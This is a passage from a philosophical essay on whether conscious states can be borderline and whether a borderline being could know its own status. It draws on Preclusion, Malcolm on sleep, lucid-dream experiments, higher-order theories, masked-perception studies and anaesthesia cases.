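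Barnett's objection is therefore stronger for consciousness than for ordinary borderline cases such as baldness and wealth. Luck and ambivalence, the two explanations that make Preclusion plausible in those cases, work less well when the question is whether the knower herself is conscious. The objection does not disprove Preclusion, since one can still insist that knowledge requires determinate truth.

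### If there are no clear borderline cases

With Preclusion in place, there is a much shorter argument that no borderline being knows its status. So far we have assumed that some beings are clear borderline cases. Suppose that there are none, so that whenever it is borderline whether a being is conscious, it is also borderline whether it is borderline:

1. ∇C → ∇∇C
2. ∇∇C → ¬K∇C

The second line is Preclusion applied to ∇C. Together, the lines imply that no borderline being knows that it is borderline. The argument does not involve occurrent states or rely on the assumption that knowledge requires consciousness.

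Hall states the first line as a principle about consciousness. Susanne Bobzien defends a similar view about vague terms in general, which she calls columnar higher-order vagueness. On the more familiar picture, a strip of clear borderline cases lies between the bald and the not bald, with a fuzzy margin on each side, and these margins have fuzzy margins too. On Bobzien's picture, there is a single zone with no clear borderline cases. Everyone in it is borderline bald, borderline borderline bald, and so on without end.

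The short argument applies more widely than Hall's because it holds however the knowledge is obtained. The anaesthetist seemed to have stored knowledge of her status during her operation. If there are no clear borderline cases, she had no such knowledge, however good her theory was, and a doctor who examined her would not know her status either. If the principle holds for vague terms generally, nobody can know that a man who earns $200,000 a year is a borderline case of being rich.

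This last result is difficult to accept, because such cases seem easy to recognise. Diana Raffman argues that they are less clear than they look. According to Christian Lee's account of her argument, competent speakers are never *required* to call something borderline, and somebody who calls the same man bald, or not bald, has made no mistake. If so, it can hardly be clear that the man is borderline. Lee disagrees. He finds that people readily say "sort of" or "unclear whether" if offered these words beforehand, and often start by calling a man like Harry "balding". He also thinks a competent speaker should be ambivalent about such a man and should not simply call him bald.

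Wright has argued against clear borderline cases on the ground that a vague word can have no last case to which it applies. Lee answers that there can be an exact income at which people become rich, as long as it is vague which income that is. Anyone who accepts classical logic can accept this answer, since classical logic already implies that there is such an income.

A defender of the first line need not accept all of Bobzien's view, because the line might hold for consciousness but not for wealth. The defender would then need a reason specific to consciousness. In the scoring example, a snail at 50 is as far as possible from both clear consciousness and clear unconsciousness, just as a man on a middling income is far from both wealth and poverty. It is not obvious why the man should be a clear borderline case if the snail is not.

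Doubts about Preclusion also weaken the short argument as much as the longer one. If Dorr is right to replace Preclusion with the weaker principle, then ∇∇C implies only that nobody determinately knows that ∇C. Hall drew the same conclusion about the snail from the premise that its knowledge would have to be occurrent, but here the conclusion also applies to the doctor and the anaesthetist.

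## Does recognising one's own borderline status cancel it?

Suppose the half-woken patient definitely thinks "I am a borderline case." If Hall is right that occurrent thought requires consciousness, then she is clearly conscious and her thought is false. It would be false whatever her evidence, even if she were only guessing. One might conclude that the thought makes no sense, or that a being loses its borderline status by noticing it.

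### Thoughts that are false whenever someone thinks them

A patient who thinks "I am a borderline case now" at 9:04 does not contradict herself, because other people can think the same thing about her and be right. A doctor at her bedside may think "she is a borderline case now", and the patient may have thought "I will be one at 9:04" while signing the consent form. All three thoughts attribute the same condition to her at 9:04, so if that condition were impossible, all three would be false. Her present-tense thought has a special problem only because she has to be thinking to have it.

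"I am not thinking" is similar. Nobody can think it truly, although it is true of anyone in a dreamless sleep.

Another related case is the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which the philosopher G. E. Moore made famous. It could easily be true, since people are often unaware of the weather, but it is absurd to assert. Anyone who believes the whole sentence presumably believes the first half, which makes the second half false. Only a belief about the rain has this effect; believing that grass is green would not make the sentence false. The patient's case is different. On Hall's premise, a clear thought about lettuce would show just as well that she was not a borderline case, so it is misleading to say that *recognising* her status cancels it.

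### Malcolm on "I am asleep"

In *Dreaming* (1959), Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, draws a stronger conclusion about the sentence "I am asleep". He grants that a sleeping man may utter these words, but denies that he can assert anything by them. If he could, we might take his word that he was asleep or suspect him of lying, and Malcolm finds both absurd. He groups the sentence with "I am unconscious" and "I am dead". If someone could assert any of these, his asserting it would entail that it was false.

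One might object that a sleeper could still judge privately that he is asleep, even if he can't assert it because asserting means telling other people. Aquinas thought that a sleeping man may sometimes judge that what he sees is a dream. Malcolm asks how we could verify that someone understands "I am asleep" as a description of his own present state. We would have to know that he said it, at least to himself, while he was asleep and aware of saying it. But whatever showed that he was aware of saying it would also show that he was not asleep. His report after waking would not help, because it counts as evidence only if he already knew how to apply the sentence to himself. Malcolm concludes that nobody can judge that he is asleep, and goes on to deny that people think or feel anything while asleep.

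Malcolm seems to move too quickly from "false whenever someone asserts it" to "senseless". He reasons that if a man could assert that he was asleep, the assertion could sometimes be true, which is absurd. But some sentences, such as "I am not asserting anything", are false whenever someone asserts them, and a sentence has to make sense in order to be false. Malcolm used a related argument elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* notes that he accused believers in a mechanistic view of human beings of being committed to a "pragmatic paradox".

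His argument about judging relies instead on the idea that a sentence is meaningless unless we can verify that people use it correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), many philosophers now find this demand too strict. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued that a claim about someone's mind can be justified by the simplicity and predictive success of the theory it belongs to, without a conclusive test. If they are right, we might have good reason to think a sleeper was judging something even if nothing he did could prove it.

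### Dreamers who answer questions

In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows that she is dreaming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Hearne in 1978 and LaBerge and colleagues in 1981 with showing that people can realise they are dreaming and go on dreaming, which many theorists, including Jean-Paul Sartre, had thought impossible. The dreamers signalled that they had become lucid by moving their eyes in a pattern agreed beforehand, such as right-left-right-left. They could do this because REM sleep, the stage best known for dreams, almost paralyses the body but leaves the eyes able to move.

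Four research teams later tried asking such dreamers questions. *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep* (Konkoly, Appel and colleagues, 2021) describes a 19-year-old American who had previously had only two lucid dreams. After he signalled that he was in another, the experimenters played the words "8 minus 6". Within three seconds he answered 2 by moving his eyes left and right twice, and he gave the same answer when they repeated the question. He had practised answering sums but did not know which ones they would ask.

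Success was rare. The teams tested 36 people and tried to communicate with them during REM sleep in 57 sessions, but participants signalled a lucid dream in only 15 of those sessions. During those dreams the experimenters made 158 attempts to get an answer, and received 29 correct answers, 5 wrong ones, 28 that the raters could not agree on, and no response to the other 96. One young man with narcolepsy gave 21 of the 29 correct answers, but five other people also answered correctly. In 26 of the 29 cases, the experts who scored the recordings all agreed that the person was in REM sleep.

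This is close to what Malcolm thought nobody could have. The recordings show that the person was asleep, and the answers suggest that he was aware of what he was doing. Malcolm would have said that scientists who rely on such recordings have changed the meaning of "asleep". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* recounts Hilary Putnam's reply to this kind of objection. If neurologists discovered that a virus caused multiple sclerosis, they would still be talking about the same disease as before. Similarly, researchers can discover that people think during sleep without changing the meaning of "asleep".

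Perhaps the dreamer only dreams that he is judging something. The essay *Wittgenstein on “I may be dreaming”* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that if I am dreaming when I say "I may be dreaming", then I am dreaming the remark too. Ernest Sosa holds that dreamers do not believe what happens in their dreams, but only make-believe it. This may be true of ordinary dreams, in which a person can seem to solve a problem and wake to find that the solution was nonsense. It is less plausible for the American, because he solved a real problem that came from outside the dream, and he seems to have lacked nothing that a person needs to judge that 8 minus 6 is 2.

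So there is good evidence that a person can correctly judge that she is asleep. It does not follow that a borderline being can clearly and correctly judge that it is borderline, because lucid dreamers are conscious. The man with narcolepsy reported being at a party and hearing the experimenter's voice from outside, like the narrator of a film. The experiments showed that a person can think while asleep. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point using David Rosenthal's distinction between being awake and responsive to one's surroundings and having conscious mental states. A dreamer can have conscious mental states without being awake and responsive. On Hall's premise, a borderline being has no determinate thoughts to direct its eye movements.

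One could still doubt that dreamers are conscious. Daniel Dennett once suggested that the brain might assemble a dream without any experience and load it into memory, so that the sleeper first experiences it on waking. Many philosophers think that signals from lucid dreamers count against this, since the dreamers respond while still dreaming. But if the American had no experience until he woke up, he would have done a sum while unconscious, and his case would be a counterexample to Hall's premise. Lucid dreams could therefore help a borderline being recognise its status only if they were not conscious.

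### The man who thought he had no conscious states

If thought requires consciousness, Malcolm's other example, "I am unconscious", is false whenever anyone thinks it. Even so, *Simon Browne and the paradox of “Being in denial”* (Garvey, 2001) describes how Browne, a real person, seems to have sincerely believed that he had no conscious states at all, although all the external evidence suggested that he had them. Garvey argues that Browne's philosophical views about mind and body contributed to this belief.

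If Browne could believe that he had no conscious states, then people can think a thought even if it is false whenever someone thinks it. The same should hold for "I am a borderline case." A clearly conscious woman might think this because a doctor had misinformed her, or because she felt so groggy after an operation that she mistook a faint experience for a borderline one. She would determinately be thinking it, but she would be wrong.

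Garvey uses the case against the view that anyone in a conscious state knows that she is in it. Browne apparently did not know, because he believed the opposite. This does not quite refute luminosity, which requires only that a conscious being be *in a position* to know that it is conscious. Browne may well have been in that position, since on Garvey's account his belief went against evidence that he absolutely ought to have accepted.

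The patient does not have the same excuse if her thought is true. Browne could use clearly conscious states to think about his supposed lack of them, but a borderline patient has no such states. His case therefore shows that someone can clearly think such a thought when it is false, but not whether anyone can think it when it is true.

### Thoughts that make other states conscious

What the patient's thought was about has not mattered so far, but it does matter on higher-order theories, because they hold that a mental state becomes conscious when its owner represents herself as being in it.

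David Rosenthal's version appeals to thoughts. Suppose a woman has an ache in her knee. On Rosenthal's theory, the ache is conscious if she also has the thought "I have an ache in my knee" and has not consciously worked this out from evidence. Otherwise it is unconscious. Her thought about the ache is a higher-order thought, and it must be occurrent, meaning that she is actually having it and is not just disposed to have it. But it is usually not conscious itself. For it to be conscious, she would need a further thought about it, as she might have if she deliberately reflected on her experience. If every higher-order thought had to be conscious, she would need an endless series of them to have one conscious ache.

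On this theory, a being can have occurrent thoughts without being conscious if it has no suitable thoughts about its own mental states. Rosenthal therefore has to reject Hall's premise, and it no longer follows that the patient's thought is false. "I am a borderline case" describes her overall condition without attributing any particular ache, sight or thought to her, so it does not make any of her states conscious. It need not be conscious itself either. She could determinately think it while something else made it borderline whether she was conscious, and her thought would then be true.

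But on Rosenthal's theory, if the patient notices herself thinking "I am a borderline case", her thought about that thought makes it conscious. She is then determinately conscious, and the original thought has become false. She could therefore clearly recognise her borderline status only while that recognition remained unconscious.

A thought about a particular state is more troublesome. If the patient thinks "it is borderline whether this ache of mine is conscious", she attributes an ache to herself. Unless she has consciously inferred the ache from something like a brain scan, this is the sort of thought that makes an ache conscious. In this case, recognising the borderline status cancels it because the thought is about the ache itself.

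Garvey also treats Browne's case as evidence against higher-order theories. If Browne was conscious, Rosenthal has to say that Browne constantly had thoughts such as "I am seeing a page", even though he believed that he had no conscious states. Rosenthal can reply that Browne could have had both the thoughts and the belief. The higher-order thought is about seeing a page and need not refer to consciousness, and since it is normally unconscious, Browne could have had it without noticing that it clashed with his theory of himself.

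### When a higher-order thought is borderline or mistaken

If a higher-order thought makes an ache conscious, the ache could be borderline conscious because it is borderline whether the woman has that thought. In an undergraduate thesis, *Higher-Order Thought and Borderline Cases of Consciousness*, Beach (2019) argues that Rosenthal's theory leaves no room for this because it makes consciousness an on/off matter. Beach takes consciousness to be vague, partly because of cases like the half-noticed refrigerator hum, and so concludes that not all conscious states require higher-order thoughts.

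Rosenthal's theory makes consciousness all-or-nothing only if having a thought is all-or-nothing. If a thought takes a fraction of a second to form, there may be no exact moment at which the woman begins to think "I have an ache". The thought may also break up gradually as she goes under an anaesthetic. During either process, it could be borderline whether she has the thought, and therefore whether her ache is conscious. If so, and if nothing else in her mind is a better candidate for being conscious, she is a borderline being. The theory therefore seems to allow for borderline cases, though it does not guarantee that any exist.

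To notice that her higher-order thought is only borderline present, the woman would need another thought, that she is sort of thinking that she has an ache. If she determinately has this further thought, whether she stays a borderline case depends on what happens when a higher-order thought is about something that isn't there.

A simpler example is a woman who thinks "I have an ache" when she has none. Rosenthal holds that it would be for her exactly as if she had one, so there would be something it was like to be her. In 2011 Ned Block objected that this conflicts with Rosenthal's theory, because the thought was supposed to make an ache conscious and there is no ache. Rosenthal answers that a conscious state is one that a person appears to herself to be in, and that people can appear to themselves to be in states that do not exist. Other higher-order theorists require the ache to be real,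 so on their view a mistaken thought makes nothing conscious.

The woman discussed earlier determinately thinks that she is sort of thinking about an ache. On Rosenthal's view, this is enough to make her determinately conscious, whether or not she has the thought about the ache, so her recognition cancels her borderline status. On the rival view, her recognition makes that thought conscious only if she has it, and it is borderline whether she does. She can therefore determinately recognise that it is borderline whether she has the thought and remain a borderline being, though again her recognition would have to be unconscious. Both views explain consciousness through higher-order thoughts, but they disagree about whether clear self-monitoring and borderline consciousness can exist together.

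### First-order theories and James's gaslight

On first-order theories such as global workspace theory, an ache can be conscious without any thought about it. Thinking "I am a borderline case" then does no more to make the patient conscious than any other thought would. If the thought is available widely enough for her to reason with it and say it aloud, she is clearly conscious, whatever the thought is about.

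Not all first-order theories have to treat the patient's thought in this way. Suppose, in the spirit of Lamme's view, that experience is just local activity in the brain's sensory areas, and that thinking depends on other areas. Sensory activity could then be at an intermediate level while the patient thought quite clearly. A philosopher who held this view would, like Rosenthal, have to reject Hall's premise, and could accept that the patient determinately thinks "I am a borderline case" and that the thought is true.

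Even if a being can logically recognise that it is a borderline case, the effort of doing so might change its status. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared introspecting the fleeting transitions between our thoughts to "trying to turn up the gas quickly enough to see how the darkness looks". The transitions are real, but they vanish when we stop to examine them. A patient who scores 52 on the scale of how widely signals spread may face the same difficulty. Asking herself whether she is conscious might rouse her, so that by the time she answers, she scores 65 and is clearly conscious.

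This is a claim about causes, and it could be true of human patients and false of snails. A monitor that used very little of the snail's nervous system might detect that signals were spreading to an intermediate extent without spreading them any further. Hall's premise, by contrast, implies only that a being that is clearly thinking is clearly conscious at the time, not that thinking *makes* it conscious. The patient would be wrong about being borderline even if her thought changed nothing, because she would have been clearly conscious already.

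James's comparison also assumes that the gas ends up bright enough to see by. The patient might instead have a thought so slight or poorly formed that it is borderline whether she has it.

### Recognition that is itself a borderline case

If you write "It is borderline whether anything is written on this page" in ink on a blank sheet of paper, the sentence is false. But you could write it so faintly in pencil that it is borderline whether the marks amount to writing. Then, if there is a sentence on the page, it is true, but it is indeterminate whether there is one.

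If Hall's premise is right, the patient's thought could be true in the same way. Suppose it is borderline whether she is thinking "I am a borderline case". Then, as with the snail's rhythm, she has the thought only if we make "conscious" precise in the looser way, and if we do, the thought is true.

Even a borderline being could not truly think "I am not conscious." If we draw the line around consciousness strictly, the sentence is true of her but she is not thinking it, and if we draw it loosely, she is thinking it but it is false. By contrast, "I am a borderline case" is false only when someone clearly thinks it, so it can be coherent to suppose that a being recognises its own borderline status.

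This may still be a borderline case of recognition, even though recognition seems to require that somebody definitely grasp something, because "recognise" is as vague as most verbs. A man who glimpses an old schoolfriend across a station may be a borderline case of recognising him, and nobody concludes from this that recognising people is impossible. The patient's case is stranger because it is also borderline whether she is thinking anything at all. If Hall's premise is true, the most anyone could correctly say for her is that it is borderline whether she recognises her status, and she could not clearly think even that at the time. If the premise is false, she may be able to recognise her status clearly, though on Rosenthal's theory she would not notice that she was doing so.

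## Can a clearly conscious person catch a borderline state of their own, then or afterwards?

A half-woken patient may be unable to think clearly about her own status because she is not clearly conscious. Someone who is wide awake does not have this problem, so she might be able to notice that one of her own mental states is borderline. Suppose a red triangle appears for a fraction of a second on a screen in front of a woman in a psychology laboratory, and then a jumble of lines replaces it. She clearly sees the lines and feels the chair under her, but it is borderline whether her perception of the triangle is conscious. Can she know that it is borderline?

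Let S be "my perception of the triangle is conscious", and let C be "I am conscious". Hall's premises imply at most that the woman knows ∇S only if C is true. In the snail's case C was borderline, so the snail did not determinately know its status. For the woman, C is determinately true, so Hall's argument does not limit what she knows. Preclusion stops her from knowing either S or not-S, but it allows her to know ∇S if S is clearly borderline.

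A similar argument may rule out one way of knowing it. Perhaps introspection reaches only conscious states, so she can learn about her perception by introspecting it only if it is conscious. If this is determinately true, we can replace C with S in the four-line argument about the snail and conclude that she does not determinately know, by introspecting the perception, that it is borderline. But she might still notice its effects on clearly conscious states, such as her hesitation when someone asks what she saw, just as people can tell that their neighbours are home by hearing footsteps through the ceiling.

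### A triangle that is almost too brief to see

People usually see a shape consciously if it stays on the screen for 200 milliseconds before a masking image appears, but usually not if it stays for only 30. Schwitzgebel notes that for durations in between, people are often unsure whether anything appeared. He suggests that some of these perceptions may be borderline conscious, though he does not commit to any particular example. If consciousness is closely tied to what a person can report, a perception might be borderline because they can report it in answer to some questions but not others.

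Suppose the triangle stays on the screen for 80 milliseconds. When the experimenter asks the woman what she saw, she says "Nothing, I think." When he asks whether it was a triangle or a square, she says "A triangle?" and feels she wasn't quite guessing. When he asks whether she consciously saw it, she says she can't tell. She may have been in a borderline state, but there are three other explanations.

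She may have had a faint but definite experience, such as a slight flicker on the left of the screen. She may have had a definite experience with vague content, as if something or other were there. Or there may be a definite fact about whether she experienced the triangle, which she cannot discover because the lines appeared before she could take notice. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* explains why this last possibility is appealing. If we cannot imagine a genuinely borderline case, we naturally think the indeterminacy lies only in our limited access to the mind in question.

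Thinking harder will not help her decide whether the state was borderline. If she becomes confident that there was a flicker of experience, or that there was nothing, she is reporting a definite state. "I can't tell" best fits a borderline state, but she would also say this if there were a definite fact that she had missed.

In Dorr's example, the person who won't say whether the glass is pretty full can see how much water is in it, but the woman in the laboratory cannot see how widely the signals from the triangle spread through her brain. She knows that she is unsure, but not whether more information would settle the question. We can recognise a borderline bald man because we can see his hair, but introspection does not show us whatever consciousness depends on.

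### How clearly people say they saw something

Psychologists have asked many people to rate how well they saw stimuli like the triangle, partly to find out whether conscious perception arises gradually or all at once. In some models, neural activity has to reverberate before a person consciously perceives anything, and these models predict a sudden transition. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, tested this prediction using the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images often miss another that soon follows.

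In this experiment the later target was a word, and participants rated its visibility on a 21-point scale labelled only at the two ends. They mostly did not choose the middle of the scale, though they could easily have done so. They either identified the word as well as they identified words outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

Brain recordings seem to support this result. In a lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene (2026) presented recordings that he, Sergent and Baillet had published in 2005. The early visual responses, at 96 and 180 milliseconds after the word appeared, were the same whether or not people saw it. Responses in the seen and unseen trials suddenly diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and the difference became all-or-none in later waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds.

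Other experiments have found many intermediate ratings. According to *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence*, people gave them for masked shapes, moving dots and faint striped patterns. Sergent and Dehaene also found them when they hid words with masks instead of using the attentional blink. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010), in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, retested the blink and found intermediate ratings for words and single characters. Overgaard (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, replied to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing different ways of reporting what one saw during a visual task.

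The best-known scale of this kind comes from Ramsøy and Overgaard (2004), in *Introspection and subliminal perception*. They briefly showed people masked geometric figures and asked them to identify each figure's shape, colour and position. The participants also devised their own scale for how clearly they had seen each of these. Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, recall that some participants began with six points but could not distinguish them. All of them ended up with four: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience.

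When participants rated their experience on a scale and reported none, they identified the figures no better than chance. When they could answer only yes or no, they did much better than chance on figures they said they had not seen, apparently because they had glimpsed some of them. The number of scale points people need also varies. In a pilot for a 2006 experiment by Christensen and colleagues, which showed shapes for between 33 and 100 milliseconds, participants used each of the two middle points on only about one trial in six. They had trouble telling these points apart, so the experimenters merged them into a single "vague percept".

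The dispute continues, and *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a review of ways to measure experience, lists studies on both sides. Schwitzgebel cites a 2021 paper by Sy, Miao, Marois and Tong whose title states a compromise, "Conscious perception can be both graded and discrete".

### Why graded ratings are not borderline cases

Even if awareness of brief stimuli is graded, it does not follow that any of it is borderline. Ramsøy and Overgaard define a "brief glimpse" as an experience of something being there, without any idea of what it was. Someone who has one is definitely conscious of something. The same is true of the two points above it on their scale, while the lowest point, "no experience", excludes even a feeling that something might have been there. So the scale has no point for a borderline state.

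A participant in a borderline state would presumably hesitate between "no experience" and "brief glimpse" on the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Overgaard and Sandberg say that new users most often confuse these two points. But careful instructions change how people use these labels, which suggests that much of the confusion is about what the labels mean. Adding a point labelled "borderline" would not solve the problem, because people would also choose it when they definitely had an experience, or definitely did not, but were unsure which.

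It is also unclear what the ratings measure. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* notes that current methods cannot distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. Someone who reports a brief glimpse may have been dimly aware of the triangle, or fully aware of a dim impression. Michel (2019) similarly objects that the scale measures the quality of what people perceive, not their level of consciousness. You may be very aware of a distant figure whose face you cannot make out. Overgaard and Sandberg reply that such an experience is rich in some ways and poor in others. The figure's position and outline are steady even though the face is blurred, so the experience is quite unlike a glimpse.

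Another possibility is that people perceive each feature of a stimulus either fully or not at all. Someone who sees the triangle's colour but not its shape might give it an intermediate rating. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* argues against this explanation and holds that experience is graded as a whole. *Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* argues nearly the opposite, that a person is either fully aware of something or unaware of it, and that only the amount of content varies. Even if experience is graded as a whole, that gives little support to borderline consciousness, because a very weak experience is still an experience.

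The ratings could be graded even if consciousness had a sharp boundary. *Modelling visibility judgments* adequately describes people's ratings with a model whose underlying quantities are all continuous, and takes this to be consistent with the view that visibility is gradual. But a tennis umpire's confidence that a ball was out also varies continuously with how far from the line it seemed to land, even though the ball was either in or out. The woman's confidence that she saw the triangle could vary in the same way.

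All-or-none ratings would not rule out borderline states. Schwitzgebel observes that even a sudden change takes some time, as when water freezes. His sources for the claim that brain activity is sometimes intermediate between the conscious and unconscious patterns include the 2005 recordings that Dehaene presented. If a perception passes through a borderline stage between 270 and 436 milliseconds after a word appears, the stage ends before the person can ask herself about it.

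### Could she learn to recognise one?

Suppose researchers had a correct theory of consciousness and a scanner that could detect borderline perceptions. They could show the woman thousands of triangles and tell her after each one whether her perception had been conscious, unconscious or borderline. With enough practice, she might learn to answer correctly before they told her.

She would then have a good claim to know that some of her states were borderline. Although her training would have depended on a theory, she would now be judging from her own condition, and might not know what the theory was. People similarly learn words such as "anxious" from others and then use them without help to describe how they feel. She might be responding to how the answer "triangle" came to mind, perhaps a little too easily for a guess and not easily enough for something she had seen. She would probably not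 be detecting a special borderline feel, since there is no such thing.

Hall's argument doesn't rule this out, but nobody can currently provide the training, because nobody has the scanner or an agreed theory. Overgaard and Sandberg stress that scientists cannot check people's reports against an independent view of their experience. They recommend at least 40 practice trials with their scale so that participants use its points consistently, but no instructor can tell participants which of their perceptions were borderline.

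### Feet, tones and scents

The triangle is gone before the woman can consider it. A longer sensation would give her more time, but attending to it may change it. Schwitzgebel asks whether you constantly feel your feet in your shoes, or only when you think about them. The feeling may be borderline while you are busy with something else, but when you check, you definitely feel your feet. In a comment under his blog post *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), he suggests that introspecting a borderline state might make it determinately conscious.

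In *Is consciousness vague or arbitrary?* (1996), the philosopher Michael Tye defended the view that consciousness is vague, using an example that seems to avoid both difficulties. Suppose someone listens carefully as a tone slowly fades into silence. At the beginning she clearly hears the tone, and at the end she clearly does not. In between, she is no longer sure whether she is hearing it. She was attending all along, so she does not change the experience by suddenly turning her attention to it, and the tone can fade as slowly as we like.

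Tye rejected the example in his 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*. He now thinks that people can hear silence, so the listener is definitely having an auditory experience the whole time, and only its content changes. When the tone is very quiet, that content may be vague, something like "maybe there's a faint tone, or maybe it's just silence". Shane Wagoner, a reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, adds that the listener is unsure whether there is a sound because of what her experience is like, so the experience must be like something.

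Tye also has a theoretical reason to describe the tone this way. He argues in the book that consciousness has a sharp element, which he calls consciousness* and attributes even to quarks. On his view, borderline cases come only from the other element, what a state represents, so they concern *what* someone is conscious of. Schwitzgebel finds it puzzling that anyone would add a property like consciousness* to physics to explain why consciousness seems sharp, when it may seem sharp because our imagination is limited.

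One need not accept consciousness* to think that Tye was right to give up the example of the tone. If hearing silence is an experience, the listener moves from one experience to another, and her case is like that of someone who cannot say whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle. But this reply is less convincing for another of Schwitzgebel's examples, a scent that fades as you walk away from its source. Someone who walks away from a bakery smells bread less and less until she no longer smells it. It seems odd to say that she then smells the absence of bread, or that she has been smelling the absence of bread for most of her life. If she instead stops having any experience of smell, it may be borderline for part of the walk whether she is having one.

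The scent is therefore a better candidate for a borderline state than the tone, but the walker is no better placed to recognise one. She might think "I'm not sure I can still smell it" on that stretch of pavement, but she might think the same if the experience stopped at an exact step, as Simon would say it does.

### Remembering a borderline minute

Someone who is now wide awake can also ask whether she was a borderline *being* a minute ago. Hall's argument does not apply to her answer, because she is clearly conscious when she gives it. Her answer could not strictly be knowledge from within, which concerns the present, but it might be the closest a human could come to recognising her own borderline status.

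In sleep experiments, the neuroscientist Francesca Siclari and her colleagues repeatedly wake volunteers in a laboratory and ask what was going through their minds just before they woke. Some volunteers describe a dream, some say there was nothing, and others say they were experiencing something but cannot recall what it was.

Taken at face value, this last answer reports a definite experience whose content the sleeper has forgotten, though it may sound like what a borderline being would say on waking. The experience may also have had very little content, or the sleeper may have had no experience and only formed the impression of one as she woke. The answer "nothing" is just as hard to interpret, because people might give it after a dreamless sleep, a forgotten dream or a borderline state.

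Anaesthesia raises the same problem. In the isolated forearm technique, an anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one of the patient's arms before giving the drug that paralyses her muscles. The cuff keeps the drug out of that forearm, so she can still move her hand. Some patients squeeze the anaesthetist's fingers when asked and often remember nothing of it afterwards. A patient who did this may have been clearly conscious, since following an instruction usually takes more than a reflex. So her failure to remember is poor evidence that she was unconscious, and no better evidence that she was a borderline case.

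A clear memory of waking up would not help much either. Schwitzgebel notes that many things change quickly when people wake: they open their eyes, their brain rhythms change, and they begin to recall yesterday's plans. But sleepers can be conscious, so consciousness does not generally begin at waking. Someone who remembers waking may be remembering a change from one conscious state to another. If she remembers feeling groggy, she remembers a definite experience, as both Tye and Schwitzgebel say.

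Schwitzgebel also has a more basic reason to doubt that anyone could remember a borderline state in the ordinary way. Remembering an experience from the inside means remembering what it was like, but a borderline state was not determinately like anything. He compares demanding such a memory to demanding that a shade that is only kind of green match a sample that is definitely green.

A borderline state might leave a trace in memory. Suppose a nurse says "nearly finished" while it is borderline whether a patient is conscious, and the patient later seems to remember hearing the words. Her memory is now clearly conscious, but since it is borderline whether she consciously heard the words, it is also borderline whether the memory is accurate. She would have no reason to suspect this, because it would seem like any other faint memory. If the words had left no trace, she would probably assume she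 had been unconscious. Either way, she would be likely to misclassify the borderline state.

The patient might instead work out that she had been a borderline case, as adults can work out that they were once borderline cases of being a child. Suppose she remembers a definite pain at 9:10, and her doctor tells her that she was completely unconscious at 9:00. If there was no sharp line between being unconscious and being conscious, she was a borderline case at some point during those ten minutes.

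This could be knowledge, but she remembers only the pain. For the rest she relies on the doctor and on the premise that consciousness has no sharp boundary, which Simon and Antony deny. She also cannot work out from the argument which minute it was. The anaesthetist who calculated her own drug levels can identify the minute, but she too relies on a theory.

Memory could help more if the patient's brain had recorded her condition at the time. People sometimes learn from memory something they did not know when it happened. A man absorbed in a book may notice that a clock has just stopped striking, count the strokes in his memory and realise that it is four o'clock. Suppose that the patient has a monitor like the snail's, and that it records how widely signals are spreading. After waking, she has a strong impression that she was in a borderline state a minute ago. If the monitor is reliable,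 this impression might amount to knowledge, even if she did not determinately think or know anything at the time. Schwitzgebel's difficulty does not arise, because the patient does not have to remember what the state was like.

However, the record is of how widely her signals spread, and she still has to connect this with consciousness. The snail may have had no way to do so, but the patient has the concept of consciousness and could look for a pattern. Over many operations or nights, she might notice that one kind of impression accompanies dreams she can describe, another accompanies blanks, and a third falls in between. But the impressions in between might come from dim or half-forgotten experiences, and collecting more of them would not rule this out. She would need a theory to determine which of her past states were borderline. With such a theory, she could know afterwards that she had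 been a borderline case, provided she had been a clear one.

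## Why has no clear borderline case been found, and does that show there are none?

Nobody has found an uncontroversial borderline case of consciousness, although borderline cases of baldness are easy to find. Nor does anyone yet have a theory we could use to determine whether a patient who has woken up had been a borderline case. Antony and Simon think the search has failed because consciousness could not have borderline cases. Hall's argument about self-knowledge is part of a different explanation, on which borderline cases could exist even though nobody can find a clear one.

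### Antony and the missing series

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, Antony sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving of a borderline case of anything. He argues that the concept of a conscious state cannot meet some of them, and extends the conclusion to conscious creatures. As Schwitzgebel summarises the main idea, someone who fully understands "bald" can imagine a row of men, each with slightly less hair than the one before, with clear cases at the ends and borderline cases in between. She can do this because she can say how much hair a man has without saying whether he is bald.

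Antony thinks there is no such row for consciousness, because nothing suitable could vary along it. Having a point of view, or states with a felt quality, already implies being conscious, so anything with these features would be a clear case. The number of connected neurons could vary gradually, but Antony denies that neurons are part of the concept of consciousness, because that concept has to be neutral between materialists, dualists and idealists, who disagree about what consciousness is.

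Although Simon agrees that consciousness is sharp, he thinks this argument fails. Antony's wording requires a vague concept to include something common to clear cases, borderline cases and non-cases, and mere existence would satisfy that. Antony seems to intend the stronger requirement that the concept contain a dimension whose variation explains which cases are which. This may be too strong, and Simon cites Brogaard's objection that even "bald" would fail it. He adds that someone who finds zombies conceivable might still think that only functionally complex beings could be conscious, and could then imagine a row of less and less complex beings.

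### Simon and the zombies

Simon's own argument relies on what he calls the Positive Characterization Thesis, which holds that every borderline case has a description that can show any sufficiently competent speaker what makes it borderline. If Al is 5 feet 10 inches tall and standing in a room of ordinary-sized European men, his height shows why he is a borderline case of "tall". For a shade between orange and red, pointing at it is enough. The description "borderline case of 'tall'" is also true of Al, but it doesn't count because it doesn't show why he is borderline.

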